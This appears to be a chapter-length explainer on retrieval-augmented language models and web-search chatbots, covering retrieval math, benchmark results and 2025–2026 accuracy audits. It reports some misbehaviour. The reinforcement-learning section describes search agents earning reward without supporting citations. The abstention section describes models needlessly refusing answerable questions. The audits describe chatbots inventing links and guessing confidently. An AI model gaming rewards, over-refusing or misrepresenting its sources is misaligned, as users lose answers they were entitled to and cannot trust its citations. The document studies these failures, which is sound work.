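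2. A neural network turns each passage into a vector, which is a list of numbers. This happens once, in advance, and the vectors go into an index.
3. A second network turns the question into a vector of the same length. Earlier training on questions and answers has taught the two networks to give a question and a passage that answers it similar vectors.
4. The software scores each passage by its similarity to the question.
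5. It ranks the passages and keeps the best five or ten. Some systems then have a slower model reread these and reorder them.
6. The software inserts the passages next to the question.
7. The model writes an answer from the longer text. If the passages have numbers, it can cite one after each sentence.

The similarity score is the dot product of the two vectors. The software multiplies the first number of one by the first number of the other, does the same for the second numbers and so on, and adds up the results. If q(x) is the vector of question x and d(z) is the vector of passage z, then

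score = d(z) · q(x)

p(z|x) = e^score ÷ (the sum of e^score over the passages kept)

The second line turns the scores into weights that add up to one. Real vectors have hundreds of numbers, but three are enough for an example. Let the question's vector be (2, 1, 0). The vectors and the last column of this table are invented:

| Passage | Vector | Score | Weight | Chance of answering "Tommy Morgan" from it |
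|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biography of Tommy Morgan | (2, 1, 1) | 5 | 67% | 90% |
| Article on the series | (2, 0, 1) | 4 | 24% | 10% |
| History of the harmonica | (0, 3, 0) | 3 | 9% | 5% |

Lewis and colleagues had the model answer from each passage separately and then combined the results. The probability of an answer y is

p(y|x) ≈ Σ p(z|x) · p(y|x, z)

where the sum runs over the passages kept. For "Tommy Morgan", this gives

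0.67 × 0.90 + 0.24 × 0.10 + 0.09 × 0.05 ≈ 63%

With this formula, the system can also learn to search without anyone labelling the right passage. Training lowers −log p(y|x) for the correct answer, and giving more weight to the biography does this because the correct answer is most probable given that passage. Lewis and colleagues trained the network that encodes the question in this way, along with the language model. They kept the passage vectors fixed because changing them would have meant rebuilding the index. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, training the question network raised accuracy from 41.2% to 44.0%.

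An older method, BM25, ranks passages by the words they share with the question. It reached only 31.8% on the same questions, but it did slightly better than vector search at checking claims about named people and things. For a very obscure name, an exact match is probably the best sign that a passage is relevant.

A variant of the formula takes the sum at every token instead of once per answer, so different parts of an answer can draw on different passages. When this version wrote a quiz clue about Ernest Hemingway, one passage had the most weight at the start of the title *The Sun Also Rises* and another at the start of *A Farewell to Arms*. The weights evened out after the first word of each title, apparently because the model could finish both titles from memory. The two versions did about equally well on Natural Questions.

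Many later systems skip the sum and put all the top passages into one prompt, so the model itself determines how much each passage affects the answer. *Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness of Instruction-Following Models for Question Answering* (Adlakha et al., 2023) tested ChatGPT-era models this way, with up to eight passages per question.

### Searching more than once

A single search works badly when the question doesn't name its subject. Another question in *The FACTS Leaderboard* asks in which month of 2017 the European Medicines Agency granted orphan drug designation to the drug with DrugBank ID DB11978. A page about the decision will probably give the drug's name but not this ID. The system therefore needs one search to identify the drug and another to find the decision, which came in October.

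OpenAI's WebGPT (2021), a version of GPT-3, was an early model that could search repeatedly. It typed searches, followed links and saved quotations in a text-only browser, then wrote an answer citing those quotations. It learned from examples of people doing the same task and from people's preferences between answers.

Current search agents use the same loop as a model with a calculator, and can search again after reading the results. In 2025 and 2026, developers increasingly trained these agents with reinforcement learning on questions with known answers. As with calculator calls, this training favours attempts in which a lookup led to the right answer. But if the reward depends only on the final answer, an agent can earn it even when the page it cites doesn't support that answer.

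The models in the FACTS search test averaged between three and five searches per question. Those that searched more were not generally more accurate. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest accuracy, 83.8%, and averaged 3.4 searches per question, while Grok 4 Fast averaged 4.7 and got 67.3% right.

Errors build up over several searches as they do in a long calculation. Say that each of the two searches for the drug question finds the right page 90% of the time, and that the model reads each page correctly 98% of the time. Then the chance of a correct answer is

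0.90 × 0.98 × 0.90 × 0.98 ≈ 78%

This assumes that the steps are independent, so that success at one doesn't change the chance of success at the next. But a drug that is hard to identify may also be hard to find decisions about. Failures would then tend to fall on the same questions, and the overall success rate would be somewhat higher.

A model can also recover from a failed search by trying again. If it notices the failure and retries once, with the same 90% chance of success, each search succeeds 99% of the time and the overall success rate rises to about 94%. This figure is probably optimistic, because the second attempt may fail for the same reason as the first, and a model doesn't always notice that it has the wrong page.

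### Rare facts

Retrieval helps most with facts that few documents mention. Mallen and colleagues (2022) showed this in *When Not to Trust Language Models* using PopQA, 14,000 questions they generated from a database with templates such as "In what city was X born?" They measured each subject's popularity by its monthly Wikipedia page views.

Without retrieval, the largest model tested, a late version of GPT-3, answered about 35% of the questions correctly. On the 4,000 questions about the least popular subjects, it got 19% right, compared with 16% for GPT-NeoX, an open model with 20 billion parameters, and 15% for one with 6 billion. Larger models were clearly better on well-known subjects, but size made little difference on obscure ones.

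Given one retrieved Wikipedia paragraph, a model with only 2.7 billion parameters outperformed GPT-3 without retrieval. Giving GPT-3 the paragraph raised its accuracy by 7 points, but nearly all of the gain came from less popular subjects. On popular subjects, the paragraph made no difference or lowered accuracy.

Mallen and colleagues found that larger models barely improve on rare facts, but they tested older models with 1 billion to 175 billion parameters. The AA-Omniscience results show that leading models have since learned far more obscure facts, so this finding shouldn't be treated as a general rule. Their finding that models recall common facts better than rare ones is more likely to hold, because a fact that appears in thousands of documents is still easier to learn than one that appears in a single document.

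### New facts

A retrieval index can be updated quickly, without retraining the model. Lewis and colleagues built one index from a December 2016 copy of Wikipedia and another from a December 2018 copy. They then asked about 82 political offices whose holders had changed between those dates, with questions such as "Who is the President of Peru?"

| | Correct for 2016 | Correct for 2018 |
|---|---|---|
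| With the 2016 index | 70% | 4% |
| With the 2018 index | 12% | 68% |

The weights were the same in all four cases, so replacing the documents was enough to update the answers without further training. But a system that retrieves an old page will probably name a former president, and a reader who sees a citation may assume the answer is current.

### Too many facts for the weights

A model of a given size can store only a limited number of facts, even if its training text covers every fact equally well. Houliston, Odonnat and colleagues (2025) prove in *Provable Benefits of In-Tool Learning for Large Language Models* that this limit applies to facts the model memorises but not to facts it looks up.

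They treat a fact as a name, an attribute and a value, such as "Kim Perial", "birthplace" and "United Kingdom". A type of model can solve the recall task if, for every possible set of facts, some choice of weights gets every answer right. In a talk on the paper, Odonnat (2026) states the two results informally:

- If a model has to answer from its weights, its number of parameters must grow at least in proportion to the number of facts.
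- If it has the right retrieval tool, a fixed number of parameters is enough, however many people the database contains.

A counting argument shows why the first result is plausible. If 1,000 people could each have been born in any of 200 countries, there are 200¹⁰⁰⁰ possible sets of birthplaces, and recording the correct set takes about 7,644 bits. A model that stores 16 bits in each parameter therefore needs at least 478 parameters for these facts alone, and a thousand times as many for a million people.

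With a tool, the model only needs to copy the name and attribute into a request such as "FIND birthplace FOR Kim Perial", and then copy the result into its answer. The procedure is the same for every person. The facts still take up space, but in the database rather than in the weights.

The theorem makes strong assumptions. The first result requires perfect recall and treats the facts as independent. But related facts are easier to store, and in Odonnat's experiments more correlated facts needed a smaller model. The second result assumes that the tool returns the correct value for any name and attribute. That may be realistic for a company's customer database. On the web, though, the main difficulties are finding the right page and judging whether it is true.

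Houliston and colleagues also trained small models on made-up facts. The model size needed to recall at least 95% of the facts from the weights grew roughly in proportion to the number of facts, but levelled off when models could use a database. With few facts, even models with a database memorised the answers at first. With more facts, they learned a general rule for writing database requests, and could apply it to databases they had never seen. The researchers report that teaching tool use also worked better than training new facts into the weights of larger pretrained models. This fits Gekhman and colleagues' finding that models learn unknown facts slowly and become somewhat less accurate on other facts as they do.

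### The same model with and without search

The fairest way to measure what search adds is to have one model answer the same questions with and without it. *The FACTS Leaderboard* makes this comparison for a group of questions that replace a familiar name with a description, such as "Yoko Ono's spouse" for John Lennon. Gemini models available when the researchers wrote these questions got 30% right without search and 38% with it. This small gain is close to what Mallen and colleagues found for GPT-3, and it suggests that those Gemini models were not yet good at chaining searches.

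The researchers removed every question that Gemini 2.5 Flash answered correctly without search, so its score without search on the finished test was necessarily zero. With search, it answered 60.0% of the questions correctly. This difference exaggerates the benefit of search, because the model would probably have got some of the questions right on a second attempt without search, and because the removed questions might include some that it would have got wrong with search. Other filters understate the benefit, because for some groups of questions the researchers kept only those that an earlier Gemini model had failed even with search.

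FACTS also has separate closed-book and search tests. They use different questions, so the difference between a model's two scores doesn't measure the benefit of search, but the pattern across models is informative. These are results for some models from late 2025. The share of wrong answers is 100% minus the shares of correct answers and abstentions.

| Model | Closed-book: right | Closed-book: wrong | Search: right | Search: wrong |
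|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% | 22.2% | 83.8% | 11.8% |
| GPT-5 | 55.7% | 31.0% | 77.7% | 13.2% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 30.5% | 55.5% | 73.2% | 9.9% |
| GPT-5 mini | 16.0% | 16.4% | 67.9% | 9.6% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 15.7% | 69.9% | 67.3% | 11.8% |

The best and worst of these models are about 61 points apart in the closed-book test but less than 17 points apart in the search test, where all five get between 9% and 14% of the questions wrong. GPT-5 mini answers far fewer closed-book questions correctly than Gemini 3 Pro, but with a search engine it gets four-fifths as many right as Gemini 3 Pro does. All models used the same search engine, so the remaining differences come from how they searched, how they used the results and what they had learned in training.

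Even with search, none of the models came close to zero errors on these deliberately hard questions. Controlled tests show what can go wrong when a model is given documents.

### When the passages don't contain the answer

The commonest problem in Mallen and colleagues' experiment was a retrieved paragraph without the answer. Mallen and colleagues report how often GPT-3 was right with and without the paragraph, and how often the paragraph contained an accepted answer. Their percentages imply these counts per 1,000 questions:

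| | Questions | Right without the paragraph | Right with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paragraph contains the answer | 417 | 213 | 349 |
| Paragraph doesn't contain it | 583 | 127 | 61 |
| Total | 1,000 | 340 | 410 |

GPT-3's accuracy rose from 51% to 84% when the retrieved paragraph contained the answer, but fell from 22% to 10% when it didn't. Overall, accuracy rose by 7 points, because retrieval corrected the model's answers to 17% of all questions but led it to give wrong answers to another 10% that it had answered correctly unaided.

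Mallen and colleagues' method, Adaptive Retrieval, looks up only what the model is unlikely to know. It retrieves a passage if the subject's page views are below a threshold, which they set separately for each kind of question. In the best version, GPT-3 wrote its own background passage before answering questions about popular subjects. This version got 46.5% right, 5.3 points more than the best method that treated all questions alike. Skipping needless lookups can also halve the cost of running GPT-3.

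Smaller models gained little because they knew too few answers to benefit from skipping lookups. The method also needs a popularity figure for the subject of every question, which is easy to get when the questions are built from a database but harder when users type their own.

Another remedy is to tell the model to abstain. Adlakha and colleagues gave four models a passage on a related topic that was unlikely to contain the answer. In early trials without any instruction to abstain, two of the models, Flan-T5 and Alpaca, always answered anyway. The researchers then told all the models to reply "I don't know" if the answer was not in the passages. To check for needless refusals, they gave the same instruction with the correct passage. These are the shares of Natural Questions that each model declined:

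| Model | Irrelevant passage | Correct passage |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 98.4% | 47.4% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 97.8% | 57.8% |
| Flan-T5 | 92.0% | 24.8% |
| Alpaca | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With the instruction, GPT-3.5 almost always declined to answer when the passage was useless, but it also declined nearly half of the questions it could have answered. If a search found the right passage for 700 of 1,000 questions and an irrelevant one for the rest, GPT-3.5 would decline about 627 at these rates, more than half of them needlessly. It did better on HotpotQA, where answering requires combining two passages, and declined 25.5% of the questions when it had the right passages.

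These models are from 2023, and newer ones seem to handle the instruction better, judging by the FACTS search results. GPT-5 declined only 9.1% of those questions and answered 85.5% of the rest correctly, but these figures don't show how many of its refusals were needless.

A model that strictly abstains also withholds answers it could have supplied from memory. Lewis and colleagues' system still correctly answered 11.8% of the Natural Questions items for which no retrieved passage contained the answer.

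To reduce such errors, a developer first has to know whether the search failed or the model misread the documents. *Sufficient Context* (2024) distinguishes the two by having a language model judge whether the documents are enough to infer the answer, then using another prompt to label each response as correct, abstained or hallucinated. A wrong answer is a reading error if the documents were sufficient; otherwise, the remedy is a better search or abstention.

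A sufficient passage must do more than contain the answer. A passage that lists Tommy Morgan among famous harmonica players contains his name but doesn't connect him with *The Rockford Files*. One of the published prompts for judging sufficiency swaps the definitions of "sufficient" and "insufficient", presumably by mistake, so a model that followed it literally would get every label backwards.

### When a passage and the model disagree

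A retrieved passage may also contradict what the model has stored. The model should follow a passage that names Peru's new president but not one that is a hoax, so a fixed rule, such as always trusting the documents, will fail in one of these cases.

Models can rely too much or too little on retrieved text. In Han and colleagues' experiment, described earlier, models abandoned correct answers when given a false paragraph. Mallen and colleagues cite research from 2021 and 2022 in which models instead ignored the retrieved text and relied on what they had stored.

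ClashEval, a 2024 test from Stanford University, examined these conflicts by planting altered answers, from slightly wrong to absurd, in passages. Models were more likely to accept an altered answer if it was close to the true one, or if they had given their own answer a low probability. This is sensible up to a point, but it makes small errors the hardest to catch. A model may reject a drug dose that is wrong by a factor of a hundred but accept one that is 20% too high.

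The ClashEval researchers proposed comparing the model's confidence in its unaided answer with its confidence in the answer from the passage. This only works if the model's confidence tracks its accuracy, and calibration often gets worse with tuning. Han and colleagues used a simpler remedy, instructing models to rely on stored knowledge when a document seems wrong, which helped GPT-4o much more than small open models. But that instruction would be bad advice for a question about a recent election, because the model's stored answer is likely to be out of date.

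### When the answer adds something

A model given the right passage can still produce claims that the passage doesn't support. Adlakha and colleagues gave their four models the correct passages and had people compare the responses with those passages. The passages fully supported 85.3% of the 544 responses, partially supported 9% and did not support the other 5.7%.

The partly supported answers were often close to the text. A passage about dragonflies gave their average cruising speed as about 9.9 miles per hour, but GPT-3.5 answered "10-15 miles per hour". Another question was when manufacturers replaced the lead in pencils with graphite. The passage explained that pencils had never contained lead, but Flan-T5 gave a made-up date, "1835".

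Flan-T5 was nevertheless the most faithful of the four models by the researchers' automatic measure, the share of words in a response that also appear in the passage. It scored 94.0 on Natural Questions, against 65.5 for GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 was slightly more correct, though. Its responses contained 58.0% of the words in the reference answers, compared with 54.0% for Flan-T5. GPT-3.5 also wrote longer answers, and the overlap measure penalizes paraphrase as well as invention, so its lower faithfulness score doesn't mean that a third of what it wrote lacked support.

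Newer models still have this problem. In the grounding test in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, a model must write a long answer using only a supplied document of up to 32,000 tokens. In late 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest score, 74.2%, followed by Gemini 2.5 Flash with 69.9% and GPT-5 with 69.6%, while OpenAI's o3 scored 36.2%. Gemini 3 Pro scored 20 points higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro in the search test but only 69.0% in the grounding test, so being better at finding information evidently doesn't guarantee that a model will keep to its source.

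One remedy is to check each draft against the passages before showing it to the user, but this works only as well as the checker. Adlakha and colleagues measured how well several methods agreed with their human judges, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement in ranking and 0 is none. GPT-4 reached 0.55, simple word overlap 0.50 and GPT-3.5 only 0.24. The checkers of 2023 were too weak to rely on alone. Word overlap can also miss errors that reuse the passage's words. If a passage says that an agency approved a vaccine and rejected an older treatment, the sentence "the agency rejected the vaccine" gets a perfect score because every word in it appears in the passage.

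### When a citation doesn't support the sentence

A model generates its citations like any other text, so it can cite the wrong passage, or cite the right one for a sentence that the passage only partly supports. When Adlakha and colleagues asked where the band One Direction was from, GPT-3.5 gave London, as the passage did, but added Mullingar in Ireland, which the passage didn't mention. The researchers counted the addition as correct. But if a citation followed the whole sentence, a reader would assume that the source covered both places.

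Software can rule out invented sources by allowing only citations to passages that the search returned. WebGPT cited quotations it had saved while browsing, so that readers could see the exact words. Neither method ensures that the source supports the sentence. That requires comparing each sentence with the source it cites, and automatic comparison faces the same difficulty as the faithfulness checks above. The comparison is easier for both people and programs when each sentence is short and makes only one claim, because a citation then can't support only half of the sentence.

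An accurately cited answer will still be wrong if its source is wrong. But the reader can at least open the source and judge it, which is impossible when the answer comes from the model's weights.

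## How accurate are chatbots that can search the web?

Chatbots with web search answer most factual questions correctly, but audits in 2025 and 2026 found faults in from 5% to about half of their answers. Much of that variation comes from differences in what the auditors asked and what they counted as a fault.

An audit's results can also depend on how the auditors reached the chatbot. They can type questions into the public website or app, or send them automatically through an application programming interface (API), which software developers use to connect their programs to the model. Companies may add instructions, search settings and safeguards to the public version, so the same model can answer differently through an API.

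### Twenty-two questions, every day for ten weeks

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, published the first results of a new benchmark in October 2026. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* covers ten weeks in which the charity asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested topics such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. According to TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, a Turkish news report on the study, the chatbots were Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, and the daily questions began in mid-July. Five chatbots answering 22 questions a day for 70 days would give 7,700 answers if none were missing.

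Full Fact's staff annotated responses by hand and wrote their own reference answers. They checked whether the claims were accurate and up to date, and whether the chatbot cited good sources, admitted uncertainty, gave the same answer from day to day, and handled political questions in a balanced way.

The chatbots answered many of the questions reliably, and none repeated the core falsehoods behind the more sensitive political questions. Their recurring problems were presenting old information as current, treating rules for one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere, and changing their answers for no good reason.

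Full Fact's *A benchmark for AI to build trust* doesn't specify whether the project's questions go through public apps or APIs, or whether search is on. The answers give some clues about search. On 4 August, Gemini used a migration total that ran to 1 August, which can't have been in its training data. On 15 September, DeepSeek named Keir Starmer as prime minister, although Andy Burnham had replaced him in July. This error is consistent with a model relying on its weights or on an old page.

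Gemini's answer on 4 August shows how a chatbot can find current figures and still get the answer wrong. The question was how many migrants had arrived in the UK by small boat in the first half of 2026. Full Fact's researchers worked out that Gemini had taken the total for the year so far, 14,526, and subtracted the 2,316 arrivals recorded in July:

14,526 − 2,316 = 12,210

The subtraction is right, but the total included 1 August, so Gemini had calculated this:

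(January to June + July + 1 August) − July = January to June + 1 August

Its answer was therefore too high by the number of people who arrived on 1 August. A calculator would have made no difference, just as Python didn't catch the mistake about the bakery's returned loaves. Most of the chatbots gave correct figures for this question. TRT Haber reports that Full Fact complained more generally that models sometimes calculated a wrong number when they could have cited the official statistics.

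Other answers were correct on some days and wrong on others. Asked when England last won a major football trophy, several chatbots sometimes answered 2025, when the women's team won the European Championship, and sometimes 2022, the year of its previous win. If the question had been asked only once, whether these chatbots were marked right or wrong would have depended on the day. Some answers about payments to asylum seekers gave the weekly rate as £8.86, although it had risen to £9.95 in June 2025, more than a year before the test.

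Chris Morris, Full Fact's chief executive, said that the chatbots sounded equally confident whether an answer was correct or out of date. He sees this as the real problem because readers get no hint about which answers to check.

The study's main strength is that it repeated its questions daily. But 22 questions are too few to estimate how often chatbots are wrong in general, and Full Fact chose them partly for their civic importance. Chatbots can do much worse on other questions. In an earlier trial, Full Fact (2026) asked models about fake images and false claims circulating online, and the models made dozens of major errors.

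### Questions about the same day's news

A much larger test, *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026), used news only hours old. The researchers collected articles from six regional BBC services every day from 9 to 22 February 2026. Gemini 3 Flash turned them into multiple-choice questions, written in the language of the article, about specific details such as the host city of a round of peace talks. The researchers put 2,100 questions to six models with the providers' own search switched on. The paper describes this as a test of the products people use, but it lists the models by their API names, so the questions probably went through APIs.

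Gemini 3 Flash answered 95.6% of the questions correctly, Grok 4 95.0%, Gemini 3 Pro 93.7%, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 90.4% and GPT-5 85.0%. The older and smaller GPT-4o mini got 69.0%. With search off, the models tested got 51% to 61% right, compared with 89% to 97% with it on. This difference directly measures how much search adds on questions where it should help most.

The scores would have been lower without answer options. Each question had five options, so random guessing would get 20% right. Models without search got more than half right on events that happened after their training, evidently by inferring a lot from the options. On one day in April, the researchers also asked the questions without options, and the best systems' scores fell by 11% to 13%. A drop of that size would bring a score of 95.6% down to roughly 83% to 85%.

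Accuracy also depended on the language, averaging 79% in Hindi and between 89% and 91% in the other five languages. When answering in Hindi, the models cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet, and English sources often reported different details from the Hindi article. The BBC article alone determined the correct option, so some answers marked wrong may have been true according to another source. But a user who asks in Hindi about a local event presumably wants the details that local journalists reported.

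BBC pages are also well indexed and unusually easy to find, so Suzgun and colleagues expect lower scores on news from less prominent outlets. Gemini 3 Flash both wrote and answered the questions, so its 0.6-point lead over Grok 4 is weak evidence that it is more accurate.

Small mistakes in the question lowered accuracy far more. When the researchers altered a detail in some questions, as a user might by misremembering a story, accuracy fell to between 19% and 70%. The most vulnerable model accepted the invented detail 64% of the time. According to *Web Retrieval Flusters LLMs*, a news summary of the study, Grok 4 did best and GPT-5 worst, barely above the 17% expected from guessing among six options. Models with search still tend to accept false premises, perhaps because they search for what the user described.

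### Two election tests, 5% and 40%

The US midterm elections of 3 November 2026 prompted several more audits. One came from Innovating for the Public Good (IFPG), a non-profit organisation that studies democracy, which commissioned the consultancy Dewey Square Group to test seven products: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity, and Google's AI Mode and AI Overviews. They put real voters' questions to them about candidates, polls and how to vote. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* gives the results for October:

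| Questions | What counted | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| All | At least one clear factual error | 5.1% |
| All | A clear error or a misleading claim | 10.9% |
| How to vote | Outdated or inaccurate content | 13.9% |
| How to vote | An error that could mislead a voter | 5.9% |

Accuracy varied widely between products. Claude and Copilot produced three-quarters of the clear errors. Assuming every product answered the same number of questions, those two made a clear error in about 13% of their answers and the other five in fewer than 2%. On questions about how to vote, Claude gave wrong or outdated information a third of the time, Copilot a quarter and ChatGPT a tenth. Claude gave a user in Michigan dates for registering online and by post that were later than the actual deadlines, which could prevent someone from voting.

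All seven products commonly cited betting-market websites when asked who was winning a race, so search was evidently on for at least some questions. Part of the test ran through an API, and Anthropic objected that some of Claude's key safeguards may therefore have been inactive. IFPG replied that it had compared Claude's answers through the API with those on the website and found similar results. The objection is reasonable in principle, and such a comparison is the right way to answer it. But the comparison was internal, and NPR reports no figures from it, so outsiders can't judge how close the two sets of answers were.

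AFP's *Spewing US election falsehoods, AI chatbots face scrutiny* reports a far higher error rate, found by Forum AI, a start-up that evaluates AI models. Forum AI tested eight models and found at least one factual error in almost 40% of their answers about the election. Gemini 3.6 Flash, for example, gave 3 November as the last day to request a postal ballot in Pennsylvania, but the deadline was a week earlier. As Infobae points out, AFP did not report the number of questions, the full list of models or the method of grading. AFP also did not say whether the models ran in public apps or through APIs, but they cited Reddit threads and other web sources, which suggests that search was on. Forum AI has a commercial interest in showing that models need outside evaluation, which is another reason to want to see its method.

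Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench*, from May 2026, describes an earlier test in which four chatbots gave 12,542 answers to 3,136 prompts about politics, the economy, health and other subjects. AI judges, which agreed with a panel of experts 86% of the time, found at least one factual error in about 30% of the answers. The rate was 9% for ChatGPT, 25% for Gemini, 41% for Claude and 43% for Grok. The announcement doesn't specify whether Forum AI used apps or APIs, but the answers cited web pages, so search was on in this test too.

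### How the same chatbots can score so differently

Forum AI counted an answer as faulty if it contained any factual error, so longer answers were more likely to fail, as in OpenAI's count of responses with a major error. If each of a chatbot's claims independently has a 2% chance of being wrong, about 6% of its three-claim answers will contain an error, and about 40% of its 25-claim answers will. The same chatbot could therefore produce either IFPG's figure or Forum AI's, depending on how much it wrote. These figures are only illustrative, because neither organisation's published results include the number of claims per answer.

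Error rates also depend on what counts as an error. IFPG's rate doubles when it includes misleading claims as well as clear errors. Forum AI announced its May results with the claim that 90% of answers about the midterms were flawed, but that figure also includes answers that had a partisan slant or cited a state-controlled foreign news outlet, even if they contained no false statements.

The average also depends on which products are tested. IFPG did not test Grok, which had the highest error rate in Forum AI's May test. The other three products in that test averaged 25%. Results for individual products are closer than the averages suggest. Claude's error rate was a third on IFPG's voting questions and 41% in Forum AI's May test, while ChatGPT's was 10% and 9%. The two tests used different questions and definitions, so part of this agreement may be luck. ChatGPT did not do better than Claude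 in every test. On same-day BBC news, Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored about five points higher than GPT-5.

The AI judges disagree with experts 14% of the time, so they will sometimes flag correct answers. But they flagged only 9% of ChatGPT's answers, so false alarms can't explain why they flagged more than 40% of Claude's and Grok's, unless they wrongly flagged those two chatbots' answers much more often.

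Finally, audit results can vary with the news. NewsGuard's *AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) reports that 11 chatbots repeated a false claim or gave no answer 40% of the time in June 2025 and 25% of the time in July. NewsGuard suggested that July may have had fewer fast-moving stories. An audit in the last weeks of an election campaign, when deadlines are passing and rumours spread quickly, should find more errors than one in a quiet month.

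Reporting only the worst result can produce even higher figures. *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a review of 3,000 AI-written voter guides, in which top chatbots got basic information wrong at rates "as high as 48 percent". That is the top of a range, so it isn't comparable to Forum AI's average of almost 40%.

### The audits of 2025

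The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University ran a narrower test in March 2025, described in Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*. The researchers took ten articles from each of 20 publishers and gave an excerpt from each article to eight products with live search, including free and paid versions, for a total of 1,600 queries. Each product had to identify the article's headline, publisher, date and web address. When the chatbots couldn't find the article, they rarely declined to answer and guessed instead. The paid products gave more confidently wrong answers than the free ones. Several products made up links or cited copies of the article on other sites, and a licensing deal between a publisher and an AI company did not guarantee a correct citation.

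These results come from asking chatbots to find the source of a quotation, which few people do. The products tested, such as Grok-2, are also old. The Tow Center had found similar problems in an earlier study of ChatGPT, but nobody seems to have published a repeat with current products. Newer models probably decline to answer more readily, as GPT-5 did in the FACTS search test.

In February 2025, the BBC published the first round of an audit it has since repeated, in which its journalists reviewed chatbots' answers to questions about the news. Tech.co's *Study* reports that 51% of the answers had significant issues and that 19% of those citing BBC content contained factual errors, such as wrong numbers or dates. According to DIGIT, 13% of the quotations attributed to BBC articles had been altered or didn't appear in the article.

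A study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, followed in October 2025. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters tested consumer versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity and found a significant issue in 45% of the answers, most often with sourcing. The fall from 51% in the earlier study doesn't show that chatbots improved, because the later study covered many more countries and languages. A true statement with a missing or unsuitable source could also count as a significant issue, so the 45% isn't an error rate.

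Several generations of chatbots have named former officeholders as current ones. In the BBC's first round, ChatGPT named Rishi Sunak as prime minister months after he had left office. About 19 months later, DeepSeek made the same error with Keir Starmer. Current models are better at many things, but when asked who holds an office, they still have to account for the possibility that the answer has changed.

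### Which errors would a better search fix?

The errors in these audits fall into five groups:

| Error | Example | Would a better search fix it? |
|---|---|---|
| Stale source | DeepSeek named Starmer as prime minister in September 2026 | Usually, if the model searches and checks the date |
| Wrong source | Chatbots cited betting odds when asked what the polls showed | Often, if a better page exists |
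| Wrong place or person | Claude described Representative Don Davis as a former school superintendent, confusing him with someone else | Sometimes |
| Misreading | Chatbots misread international figures on the cost of childcare | No |
| Faulty calculation | Gemini counted 1 August in the first half of the year | Only by finding the finished figure |

This sorting involves some guesswork, because the cause of a wrong answer isn't always clear. Claude's Michigan deadlines could have come from an old page, from another state's rules or from a misreading of the right page. Of the sources discussed here, only *Web Retrieval Flusters LLMs*, by Suzgun and colleagues, counted causes across a large sample. It found that retrieval failed in 38.8% of the errors. In another 32.7%, the model found a page on the right topic but took a detail from it that did not answer the question. When a model found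 the correct source, it almost always extracted the right answer.

That suggests a better search could prevent most errors of this kind, but perhaps not as many as the combined 71.5% implies. In the second group, the search had already returned something relevant, and the model also needed to reject pages that covered the same event or mayor but weren't the one the question was about. The questions also asked for single details from news articles, which gave the models few opportunities to miscalculate or to misquote someone in a long answer.

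A better search also can't find a correction that nobody has written yet. In late October 2026, Google's AI Overviews, Gemini and Copilot all repeated a false allegation against James Talarico, a Senate candidate in Texas, when NewsGuard asked about it. After fact-checkers debunked the claim, AFP tested the tools again and found they cited the fact-checkers. Microsoft said little reliable information existed at the time of the first test. However, a published correction isn't always enough. In Full Fact's earlier trial, models repeated misinformation both before and after the charity wrote about it.

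NPR reports that political campaigns now write web pages specifically for chatbots to find and repeat. If a search engine ranked these pages highly because they closely match the question, the chatbot's answers would get worse.

Chatbots can make mistakes about places and people even when they find an accurate page. If someone in Cardiff asks about a rule that differs between England and Wales, the chatbot has to ask where they live or give both versions. If it relies on an accurate page about England, its answer will be well sourced but wrong. Chatbots can also confuse people who share a surname. In Forum AI's test, Claude attributed two quotations to Representative Raul Grijalva, who had died months earlier, although the original report attributed them to Adelita Grijalva.

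Chatbots can also misread good sources. In the same test, Claude had the highest average score for source quality, yet 41% of its answers contained a factual error. Financial answers were especially prone to errors of detail, such as reporting a year-to-date return as the return for the last twelve months. Fixing these errors requires checking answers against the source, which also proved necessary in controlled tests of retrieval.

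### Would people do better?

No published study seems to have measured how often people make mistakes on the same questions. The audits compared chatbots' answers with reference answers or with the judgement of experts who had time to check. They therefore show how far chatbots fall short of a correct answer, but not whether a voter would be better off using an ordinary search engine.

In *Can AI answer your money questions?*, the British consumer organisation Which? says it pitted its journalists against the free versions of five AI tools, all of which searched the web. Its researchers marked the tools' answers to 15 common personal finance questions, and the tools' average marks for accuracy ranged from 58% to 67%. These marks are not the percentage of answers that were correct. The published table has no scores for people, so it doesn't show whether the journalists would have earned higher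 marks without knowing the answers in advance.

The Tow Center tested chatbots only on excerpts that, when pasted into Google, brought up the original article in the first three results. A person could therefore have found each article in a minute or so, and the difficulty of the task doesn't explain the chatbots' failures.

To compare chatbots fairly with people on voting rules, researchers would need to give voters the same questions and an ordinary search engine, then have both sets of answers graded by people who don't know which are which. They would also need to record how long the voters took and how many gave up. Some voters would read last year's deadline on an old page, as a chatbot can. If the voters got 15% of the answers wrong, IFPG's 13.9% would look acceptable on average, though Claude's one in three would still look bad.
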